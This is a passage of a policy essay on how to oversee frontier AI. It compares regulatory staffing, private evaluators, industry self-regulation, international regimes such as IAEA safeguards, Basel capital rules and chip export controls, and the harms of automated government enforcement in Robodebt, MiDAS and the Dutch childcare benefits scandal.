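The most direct remedy is to hire people who understand the technology. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes want ordinary regulators to employ computer scientists to work alongside their lawyers, for example by testing at scale how a model interprets a legal duty. Both work for Norm Ai, a company that sells AI for legal compliance, and much of their case is that better-informed officials would relax outdated rules. But in-house engineers could just as well notice when a rule is too weak.

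A statute could make such a staff harder to neglect. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the testing center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a later vote.

Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. In 1984, while President Reagan was promoting a defense against nuclear missiles, the office published a study by Ashton Carter, a physicist with access to classified research. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defense was too remote a prospect to build public expectations or policy on. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the study, but the office refused.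 Members of Congress could then question the administration using a source independent of the Pentagon and its contractors. They remained free to fund the program, and they did.

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for restoring the office or building something like it, because Congress now learns about AI mostly from lobbyists, the executive branch and a few experts of varying independence. The Government Accountability Office has taken over part of the work with a science and technology team it set up in 2019. Another advantage of advisers in the legislature is that a president cannot reassign them. But without a legal right to see models and test results, they would be reading the same company documents as everyone else.

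The same essay proposes a network of federally funded experts, based at the Federal Trade Commission, who would help state attorneys general and courts evaluate AI products. Their help would be especially useful because attorneys general enforce the state AI laws and most have few technical staff. The author concedes that Congress would probably fund the network only under a Democratic president.

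Employees are another source of independent knowledge, and a much cheaper one. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Asterisk supports, would protect workers who report a serious AI danger even if no one has yet broken a law. If the Labor Department failed to decide a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the worker could go straight to federal court. At Boeing, employees knew about the simulator test years before the first crash. The FAA might have learned about it too if those employees had had a protected way to report it and one of them had used it.

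Companies may also share more with an intermediary than with a regulator. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* compares two schemes. Many companies joined a federal program for exchanging information on cyber threats, but an inspector general found in 2020 that few of them had contributed anything useful. Airlines and manufacturers have been more forthcoming with MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that runs a database of pooled, anonymous safety reports. But the database did not reveal the problem with MCAS. Pooled reports are much better for finding patterns in events that many companies experience than for finding what one company has kept to itself.

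### Licensed private evaluators

If a government cannot pay enough to hire experts, it could require developers to pay for them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which could be companies or nonprofits. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the license of any that missed the targets.

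The plan solves the salary problem, because a private regulator could pay market salaries. Officials would also need less expertise, because they would judge results rather than methods. This works best when results are visible, as when a transport department counts crashes. Nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has not yet happened, so for the gravest AI risks officials would have to judge the evaluators' methods. That would require much of the expertise the plan was meant to spare them.

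Competition among regulators can also reward leniency. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal bank regulator, relied on fees from the banks it supervised, and some large banks could choose a different regulator. The mortgage lender Countrywide came under its supervision in 2007. Another of its banks, Washington Mutual, supplied between 12 and 15 percent of its revenue. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office two years later. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy draw a similar warning from the credit-rating agencies, which, before the financial crisis, took fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated.

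An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence that better rules can help a regulator that knows less than the firms it oversees. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator on 473 industrial plants. Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors commonly reported emissions just under the legal limit regardless of the actual level. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants responded by polluting less.

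An AI law could copy each of these features. The Illinois act requires an independent auditor, but the developer still hires it. Random assignment would take that choice away from the developer, provided there were enough competent evaluators. Repeat testing would need a public body able to run the tests itself. In Gujarat, the second test was another reading from the same smokestack, but for a frontier model it could take weeks of skilled work and a great deal of computing.

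In 2023, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han built a game-theoretic model of regulatory markets and found that paying private regulators only for catching unsafe behavior could backfire. Developers would learn to behave just well enough for the level of scrutiny they faced, leaving the regulators little reason to invent better tests. The researchers recommend that the government pay the regulators routinely and withhold payment when they miss something they should have found, which would work only if someone discovered what they had missed.

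### An industry self-regulatory body

The proposal with the most support from AI companies is a self-regulatory organization modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes rules for them, inspects them and can expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI equivalent in July. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. The Trump administration was already considering a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

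The arrangement no longer includes the government. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李 summarizes the plan in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. A White House order on a public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Their Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its first round of evaluations would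 probably not cover Meta and many open-source developers.

An essay from the Cato Institute draws on the history of securities regulation to explain why such a body may not stay private. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Self-regulation then failed often enough that in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve and change the private bodies' rules. Courts have also pushed toward more SEC oversight. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

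This pressure comes from the Constitution, which generally bars Congress from giving a private group coercive power without government supervision. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market would therefore need close supervision, which would bring back many of the delays that made self-regulation attractive. Cato proposes several specialized private bodies, each testing for particular risks under an agency that already knows the field, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biology. CAISI would set a common minimum standard. A public agency would make any decision to suspend a model or punish a developer, or would at least have to review it promptly.

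In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), Graham Steele, a Treasury official under President Biden, draws on financial history to argue that a self-regulatory body could do part of the work but never all of it. He worries that the private regulator will displace the state, whereas Cato worries that the state will absorb it. He also worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

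Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, shares Steele's concern. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he wants assurance that AI companies will make decisions in the public interest. In October, he objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the president's voluntary accord lets developers define the scope of their own oversight. He and Blair Levin had argued earlier, in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*, that without enforceable, uniform standards some companies would cut corners and leave others to bear the consequences.

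Nasdaq's history supports Steele and Wheeler's view that outsiders are needed. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers in 70 of the stocks almost never quoted an odd eighth, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. When newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several major stocks dropped the practice almost at once. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police its members. Congress had strengthened the SEC's supervision two decades earlier, but the discovery still came from two outsiders with access to price data. If an AI standards body kept its test results confidential, outsiders would lack the equivalent data.

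Self-regulation does even worse without government backing. The chemical industry created a program called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had been reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies that hadn't joined. At the time, the program had no outside inspections and no real penalties.

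An essay in Lawfare argues that a federally supervised organization is needed because AI risk is a collective action problem, in which each company loses by being careful alone. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Stavros Gadinis (2026) instead prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Independence would protect the evaluators from the president, but they would still need a way to make a reluctant developer comply.

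Insurance could supply part of that pressure. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual insurer, a company owned by its customers. Each developer would lose money when another had an accident, so each would have a reason to enforce standards and examine the others' incidents. American nuclear utilities have a similar arrangement. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, and its ratings affect what they pay their mutual insurer.

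Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute dealt with Peach Bottom, a badly run nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The institute's inspectors criticized the plant for years, and the owner did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's board that management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left. The industry's inspectors had understood the problem well before the government acted, but the owner did not take them seriously until the plant had closed.

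## Whether national checks can hold over a technology that crosses borders

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant because it was in Pennsylvania. An AI company can train a model in one country, run it in a second and sell it in a third. If it publishes the weights, people everywhere can keep using the model whatever a regulator decides. American railroads posed a similar problem in the 1880s, when the states lost control of long-distance rates and Congress took over.

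### Wabash

The US Supreme Court case *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (1886) began with two carloads of freight bound for New York. The railroad charged one customer 15 cents per hundred pounds from Peoria, Illinois, and another 25 cents from Gilman, 86 miles closer to New York. Illinois law forbade railroads to charge as much or more for a shorter trip, and it let customers sue for three times their losses. The state's highest court held that the law covered at least the part of each trip inside Illinois.

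The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Samuel Miller wrote that each shipment was a single voyage, and that interstate trade could become unworkable if every state along the route set its own prices. He thought Congress was better placed to make fair rules because of its "enlarged view of the interests of all the States". Illinois could still regulate trips that began and ended in the state, such as Cairo to Chicago. Miller admitted that some of the Court's earlier opinions, which he had joined, had seemed to let states act until Congress did.

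Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission a few months later. The ruling probably hurried it along, though both chambers had already passed rival railroad bills earlier in 1886. As the episode illustrates, when a technology outgrows a jurisdiction, power over it tends to move up a level, and the checks on that power have to move too. In 1887 the country already had federal courts and an elected Congress to provide those checks. Even so, shippers lost their state remedy at once and waited until 1906 for a federal commission with clear power over rates.

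No legislature or court has that kind of authority over national governments. Governments that have moved regulation above the national level have had to improvise checks, and the ones they devised for nuclear material are very different from those for banks.

### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2020), the agency must verify that a country's declaration of its nuclear material is correct and complete. For decades inspectors concentrated on correctness. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, partly at a site they regularly visited. In 1997 the agency approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors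 wider access, but each country decides whether to sign one.

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes what happens when inspectors find a violation. They report it to the agency's director general, who passes the report to a board that now has 35 member governments. The board makes a formal finding and must then report the country to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It had dealt with six such cases by 2022, according to the Vienna research center VCDNP (2022). The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

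The case of Iran tested this procedure in September 2026. The board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Gauquelin and Zappei reported in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The agency had not had access to key sites since Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025. It no longer knew what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the level needed for a bomb. Eight days after the board's vote, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

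The inspectors could establish that they had lost track of the uranium, but neither they nor the board could make Iran let them back in. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, reports that Iran still let inspectors visit one site, the Bushehr power plant, because Russia insisted. Russia built Bushehr and supplies its fuel, which gave it leverage there that the agency lacked.

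The regime also has the least power over the five countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. They decide which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors, and they hold vetoes on the UN Security Council. An AI agency built on this plan could not compel inspections in the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are, and either country could block any penalty.

International inspectors can still be useful against a powerful government by contradicting it in public. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents purporting to show Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. The Bush administration had used the alleged purchases in its case for war. It invaded Iraq within two weeks anyway, but voters and legislators had learned something they could not have found out themselves.

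### Bank capital standards

The international rules on bank capital grew out of a complaint about foreign competition. In 1983 Congress pressed American regulators to make banks hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The banks objected that Japanese rivals with less capital would undercut them. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a joint standard, which meant foreign banks might have to meet it to do business in New York and London. Japan and the other main banking countries soon reached an agreement with them. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, adopted a common minimum of 8 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk.

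The Basel Committee now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a guide from Poland's financial regulator, KNF. Under its charter, the committee has no authority over governments and its decisions have no legal force. National regulators turn its standards into binding rules and inspect their own banks. The committee reviews those rules, and in 2014 it found the European Union's "materially non-compliant", but it could not make the EU change them. Governments can also do less than they agreed. After American banks campaigned against a large increase in capital requirements, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision said in 2024 that regulators would roughly halve the increase for the biggest banks.

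The Basel Committee's standards spread far beyond its members without a treaty or an international inspector, but a widely adopted standard can still be unsound. In the summer of 2007, British regulators approved Northern Rock's use of its own risk models under the new Basel rules. The bank planned to pay its shareholders more as a result, but that September its depositors lined up to withdraw their money.

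The Bank of Credit and Commerce International operated in about 70 countries, and no single regulator saw all its accounts. After authorities in several countries shut it down for fraud in July 1991, Congress generally barred foreign banks from opening American branches unless a home-country regulator supervised the whole bank. The American regulator stayed answerable to American courts and legislators, and foreign governments had a reason to improve their own supervision. This looks like a better model for AI than the IAEA because it needs no new world body. But it works only on companies that want to enter the market, and a developer who publishes weights for anyone to download may not care about being barred.

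### Global administrative law

Neither the IAEA's board nor the Basel Committee answers directly to voters. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, argue that such bodies do the work of administrative agencies and need similar constraints. They define global administrative law as the principles and mechanisms that make these bodies accountable, especially through standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision and legality, and through effective review. People affected by a decision should be able to comment on it, learn the reasons for it and seek an independent review. The definition covers formal organizations such as the UN, networks of regulators such as the Basel Committee, and some private bodies, including the International Olympic Committee.

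Some of these checks already existed in 2005. The Basel Committee had posted drafts of its new capital rules, invited comments and given reasons for its revisions. The World Bank had an inspection panel to hear complaints from people affected by its projects, though it could not stop them. National institutions supplied other checks. Congress, for example, required American regulators to report to it before agreeing to recommendations from international financial groups.

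The Security Council keeps a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, whose assets governments must freeze. Three Swedish citizens of Somali descent told a European court that the Council had listed them by mistake and without due process. The court denied them immediate relief, but the Council's sanctions committee soon removed two of them and set up a procedure for requesting removal. Kingsbury and colleagues called that procedure highly problematic because it gave listed people no rights of their own and made them rely on a government to take up their case.

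Later events support their belief that courts could push the Security Council further. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because no one had shown him the evidence against him. The Council created an independent ombudsperson the next year. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the whole committee rejects it or a member refers it to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, 11 years after he went on it. The European court had no power over the Council, but the Council needed European governments to carry out its decisions. An international AI body that relied on national enforcement would face the same pressure.

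The best-known objection is that fair procedure can make an unfair institution look legitimate. *Co-option and Resistance* (Chimni 2005) argues this from the perspective of developing countries, using a World Trade Organization (WTO) case. The United States had banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require nets that let sea turtles escape. The WTO's appeals body ruled that those countries deserved a chance to be heard. Kingsbury and colleagues consider the ruling a striking advance. Chimni replies that it only required the United States to negotiate, and he quotes a scholar who noted that the United States revised its procedures but kept requiring the same equipment.

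Kadi said the Council had sanctioned the wrong man, and a hearing can correct that kind of mistake. The shrimp exporters objected to the policy itself, and a hearing gave them no power to change it. Similarly, a country that wants American AI chips might win the right to comment on export controls and still get no chips.

Chimni adds that large corporations can afford to make the most of hearings and comment periods. He puts more hope in social movements and nongovernmental organizations, since courts are rarely available at the international level. Harlow (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, doubts that universal principles exist or would be desirable. She considers administrative law mainly a Western construct that protects Western interests, and worries that it turns political questions into litigation. The legal scholar Sujith Xavier disputes that the field has incorporated the concerns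 of poorer countries, and points to the use of administrative law in colonizing North America.

In *The Concept of 'Law' in Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury (2009) defended the idea by arguing that these principles count as law when they meet requirements of "publicness", such as legality, rationality and proportionality. That explains why they might be law, but not who benefits from them. The original article conceded that no one had a convincing theory of democracy at the global level and that the Security Council's sanctions met only minimal standards. It also described arms control as a field in which governments traditionally keep control. Governments are therefore likely to accept less of this law the more they treat frontier AI as a weapon.

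### Published weights and scarce chips

American businesses are quickly adopting Chinese AI models that no American licensing agency could recall, because the weights are already public. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that both startups and large companies use these open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs call this a security risk that would take years to undo, and they want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

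Their proposal shows how much a national government can still do. The government has no authority over the Chinese developer, but it has authority over Airbnb and can set conditions on how a company uses any model, wherever the model came from. But rules on business use will not stop a criminal who downloads the same model, so they work much better against risks like discrimination or data leaks than against cyberattacks.

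Governments can control hardware more easily. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States has restricted exports of the best chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centers in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 aims to close this gap. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a client alert by Morrison Foerster.

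Losing that access could slow Chinese developers considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. But the controls may also encourage China to make better chips of its own, which would eventually make the controls less effective, and they don't restrict models that are already public.

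Inspectors abroad need the host government's consent, much as the IAEA's do, but here the inspecting country is also the supplier. In October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that it could restrict exports to foreign companies whose governments blocked its checks for 60 days. By December it had completed enough checks with China's commerce ministry to remove about 25 Chinese companies from a warning list. The United States, like Russia at Bushehr, had leverage as a supplier, and it used that leverage to get access for its inspectors.

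### The agreements of late 2026

None of the recent international agreements on AI uses this kind of leverage. On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

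The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are talking directly about AI. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and legislators and citizens can't hold a government to a promise that isn't in writing. An incident channel can still help even if neither side can enforce anything. American and Soviet naval officers met regularly under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and dangerous encounters between their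 ships became less common.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The IAEA's experience raises the question of who could act on the overseers' findings. If only the Security Council could, the United States and China could each use its veto to protect its own companies.

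| | Who decides | Who inspects | Who can overrule or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA board of 35 governments | IAEA inspectors, if the country admits them | Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions |
| Bank capital standards | Basel Committee | National supervisors | National governments, by not adopting the standard |
| US chip controls | Commerce Department | US officials, if the host government agrees | Congress, and courts on narrow grounds |
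| Paris Call | Each signer | Outside testers "where appropriate" | No one has power to enforce it |

### China as a reason to do less, or more

Foreign competition gives a government an excuse for weak oversight at home. Koonin's warning of "strategic abdication" is one version of the argument that every delay for an American developer helps a Chinese one. The argument is partly right, because a review that took years, like the one for the fine-particle standard, could cause American companies to lose their lead. But testing a model can take only weeks, while Moonshot reportedly fears a delay of about six months from losing overseas chips. A government that can slow its rivals by months has time for a few weeks of testing at home. The banks' complaint about Japan in the 1980s also had some merit, and regulators responded by bringing Japan into the agreement instead of dropping the standard.

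The same rivalry can justify powers that courts rarely review. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the chip rules, exempts decisions made under it from the notice-and-comment and judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still claim that the government violated the Constitution, but it generally can't argue that the decision was arbitrary or ignored the evidence, as it could against most agencies. Judges are also cautious about second-guessing the government's security claims in the cases they do hear. In January 2025, one week after hearing the case, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and gave substantial weight to the government's judgment about the threat.

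The two dangers can reinforce each other. If fear of China keeps Congress from passing an ordinary safety law, officials faced with a dangerous model will use whatever powers they have, and the strongest come from security law. The exemption from ordinary review helps explain why the June dispute over Anthropic's models ended in negotiations rather than a judgment.

Courts can require fair procedure in security cases without deciding how dangerous a foreign country is. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese citizens, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls still had a constitutional right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The government later settled. Congress could give AI developers the same right in the export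 control law and require the government to produce its evidence within weeks.

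## Whether automated enforcement frees the state from its old limits

The right to see the government's evidence, which Ralls won in 2014, helps little if officials have no evidence. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that when Michigan workers challenged a state computer's findings that they had committed unemployment fraud, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence. The computer had followed simple rules written by programmers. Governments are now buying AI that can read documents, weigh facts and draft orders. This AI would let them pursue many more people and could make each accusation harder to explain.

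### How a tool for policing AI companies could police everyone

A government can use AI to police AI companies, to police everyone else, or to help courts, legislators and citizens oversee officials. Much of the technology is the same for all three purposes.

A regulator of frontier AI would probably need AI itself, because people have more conversations with the leading models each day than any staff could read. Suppose the regulator used a model to search a developer's logs for people trying to make a pathogen. With a new instruction, the model could search the same logs for people who mentioned unreported income, an expired visa or a planned protest. A crash-test laboratory can't be redirected to tax investigations in this way. The government would also already have legal and technical access to the logs, which is hard to get. The NSA could look for antiwar activists in telegrams partly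 because the telegraph companies were already handing the messages over.

A law that gives a regulator access to logs should therefore limit what it may search for and which other agencies may see the results. Congress would also have to address data the government can buy. Amodei wants to stop agencies from buying information that people shared with private companies and analyzing it in bulk, because AI can infer far more from it than older software could.

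### Why legislators wrote harsh penalties

The IRS audits fewer than one in a hundred individual tax returns. Most agencies likewise let most violations go because they lack the staff to pursue them, and legislators know this when they set penalties. The economist Gary Becker explained in 1968 how a large penalty can make up for a small chance of getting caught. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a $1,000 fine that reaches one violator in 20 has an expected penalty of $50. If software catches every violator, the expected penalty rises to $1,000, even though the legislature never voted to raise it. To restore the old level, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $50.

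In New York City, a speeding ticket from a camera costs less than one from a police officer and, unlike the officer's ticket, adds no points to the driver's license. A camera catches nearly every speeding car that passes it, but the fine is only $50 and applies only to people driving more than 10 miles per hour over the limit. State legislators had a chance to set a lower penalty because the city needed their permission to install the cameras. An agency that adds AI to its existing work usually needs no new law, so no one has to reconsider the old fines.

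AI companies could face the same problem. The July FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day may be reasonable for a developer that hides a serious incident. But a regulator whose software found every late form could threaten a company with ruinous penalties for late filing alone.

### Rozenshtein's argument about perfect enforcement

Rozenshtein uses the term "perfect enforcement" for a state that can detect every violation and act on it. He also expects AI to tighten the president's control over officials. He imagines a president who orders the Department of Homeland Security to build one system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and starts a case against each of them. Immigration officers would carry out the system's instructions without setting priorities. The total punishment would far exceed what Congress intended, because Congress expected officials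 to save the harsh penalties for serious cases.

Rozenshtein argues that existing law would permit total enforcement using AI. Courts have protected officials' freedom *not* to enforce the law, largely because agencies have limited resources. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the FDA to act against the drugs that states used for executions. The Supreme Court declined to review the agency's refusal, partly because an agency must choose how to spend its resources. If AI removes that constraint, a president could describe total enforcement as mere thoroughness. A bolder president might claim that the constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" requires it. Equal protection objections might also fail if the system treated identical violations identically, and due process objections might fail if it made fewer mistakes than human officials.

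The claim that the Constitution might require total enforcement is the weakest part of this argument. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to let two states sue for more immigration arrests. The Court cited limited resources, but also the executive's need to adjust enforcement as public needs change. AI would not remove that second reason. The claim that a president *may* enforce everything is harder to answer, because officials have never needed special permission to enforce a valid law.

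Automated enforcement would still face practical obstacles. American immigration courts had more than three million pending cases in 2025, and a system that flagged every overstay would add to the backlog without adding judges. Voters might also rebel. Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew no way to get bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution". If every driver, taxpayer and employer received a penalty in the same month, many would soon complain to Congress.

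A more likely danger is that officials will detect every violation and punish selectively. Robert Jackson, then attorney general, warned in 1940 that a prosecutor with enough laws to choose from can pick a person first and look for an offense afterward. That search used to take investigators months, and Nixon's White House had to ask the IRS to investigate its list of enemies. With AI, a government could keep a file of minor violations on everyone, so a future White House might only have to request its opponents' files. If the government acted only on those files, most voters would have no reason to complain.

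The same files could help defendants who claim that the government singled them out. These defendants must show that it let similar people go, but they rarely can, because they don't know who those people are. A complete list of violators would supply the proof. Congress could require agencies that build such a list to show the relevant parts to a judge.

Crowded courts protect people only when the government has to go to court before it takes their money. Agencies that pay benefits can often withhold later payments or seize tax refunds without going to court first, and the best-documented failures of automated enforcement happened in those agencies.

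### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare scandal

From July 2015 to November 2019 the Australian government ran a program, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in welfare. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, so the program spread each total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and then truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the second half. Averaging would assign that person A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 on benefits, so the program would count A$13,000 as undeclared income. The government demanded repayment from people who didn't explain the discrepancy.

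Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year. At its peak, the program raised about 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Some people killed themselves after receiving a debt. The judge who approved an earlier settlement, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), thought it should have been obvious to officials that many people on welfare have casual or irregular work.

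Several checks failed first. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal sent to Cabinet the next year omitted averaging and falsely claimed that the government would assess income as before. An independent tribunal then ruled repeatedly for people who appealed. The government kept the program running and didn't appeal those rulings, though an appeal might have produced a binding decision. In November 2019, facing a test case and a class action, it stopped raising debts from averages alone. A public inquiry later released thousands of documents, which the victims' lawyers used to win a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The New Daily (2026) puts the program's total cost above A$2.4 billion, whereas the government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

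Michigan's unemployment agency launched its system, MiDAS, in October 2013. Much like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged a worker's income over three months and assigned the average to every week, according to the court opinion in vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*. It then sent the worker a questionnaire. Workers who didn't return it, or who chose certain multiple-choice answers, were found to have committed fraud, according to an appeals court opinion published by FindLaw. The system added fines of up to four times the disputed amount and could seize tax refunds and wages without an official's involvement.

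Michigan acknowledged that 93 percent of the fraud findings it first reviewed, all unchecked by a person, were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. A fuller review in 2017 found errors in 85 percent of about 40,000 fully automated findings and in 44 percent of about 22,600 findings with some human involvement. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate but left it far too high for accusations of fraud.

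Michigan stopped the fully automated findings in August 2015, after press coverage and a federal lawsuit. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) names the United Auto Workers among those behind the suit. The agency refunded money it had wrongly taken, but people who had lost homes or gone bankrupt waited much longer for damages. In January 2024, a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them.

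The Dutch scandal combined a harsh rule with software that chose whom to investigate. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and not being a Dutch citizen could raise a parent's score. Officials then examined the high-scoring families by hand. If parents could not document part of their costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were wrongly accused between 2005 and 2019, some of them before the model was in use.

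The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents, while journalists and a lawyer for the parents gathered cases. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
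| Rule automated | Average income across fortnights and claim the difference | Average income across weeks; treat silence or certain answers as fraud | Score applications for risk; officials then applied an all-or-nothing rule |
| People affected | About 433,000 | About 40,000 | About 26,000 parents, some before the model |
| Error rate | All debts based only on averages lacked a legal basis | 85 to 93 percent without human review | Unknown |
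| Duration | More than 4 years | 22 months | At least 6 years from 2013 |
| What stopped it | Test case and class action | Lawsuit and press coverage | Members of parliament, journalists and a change of course by the court |

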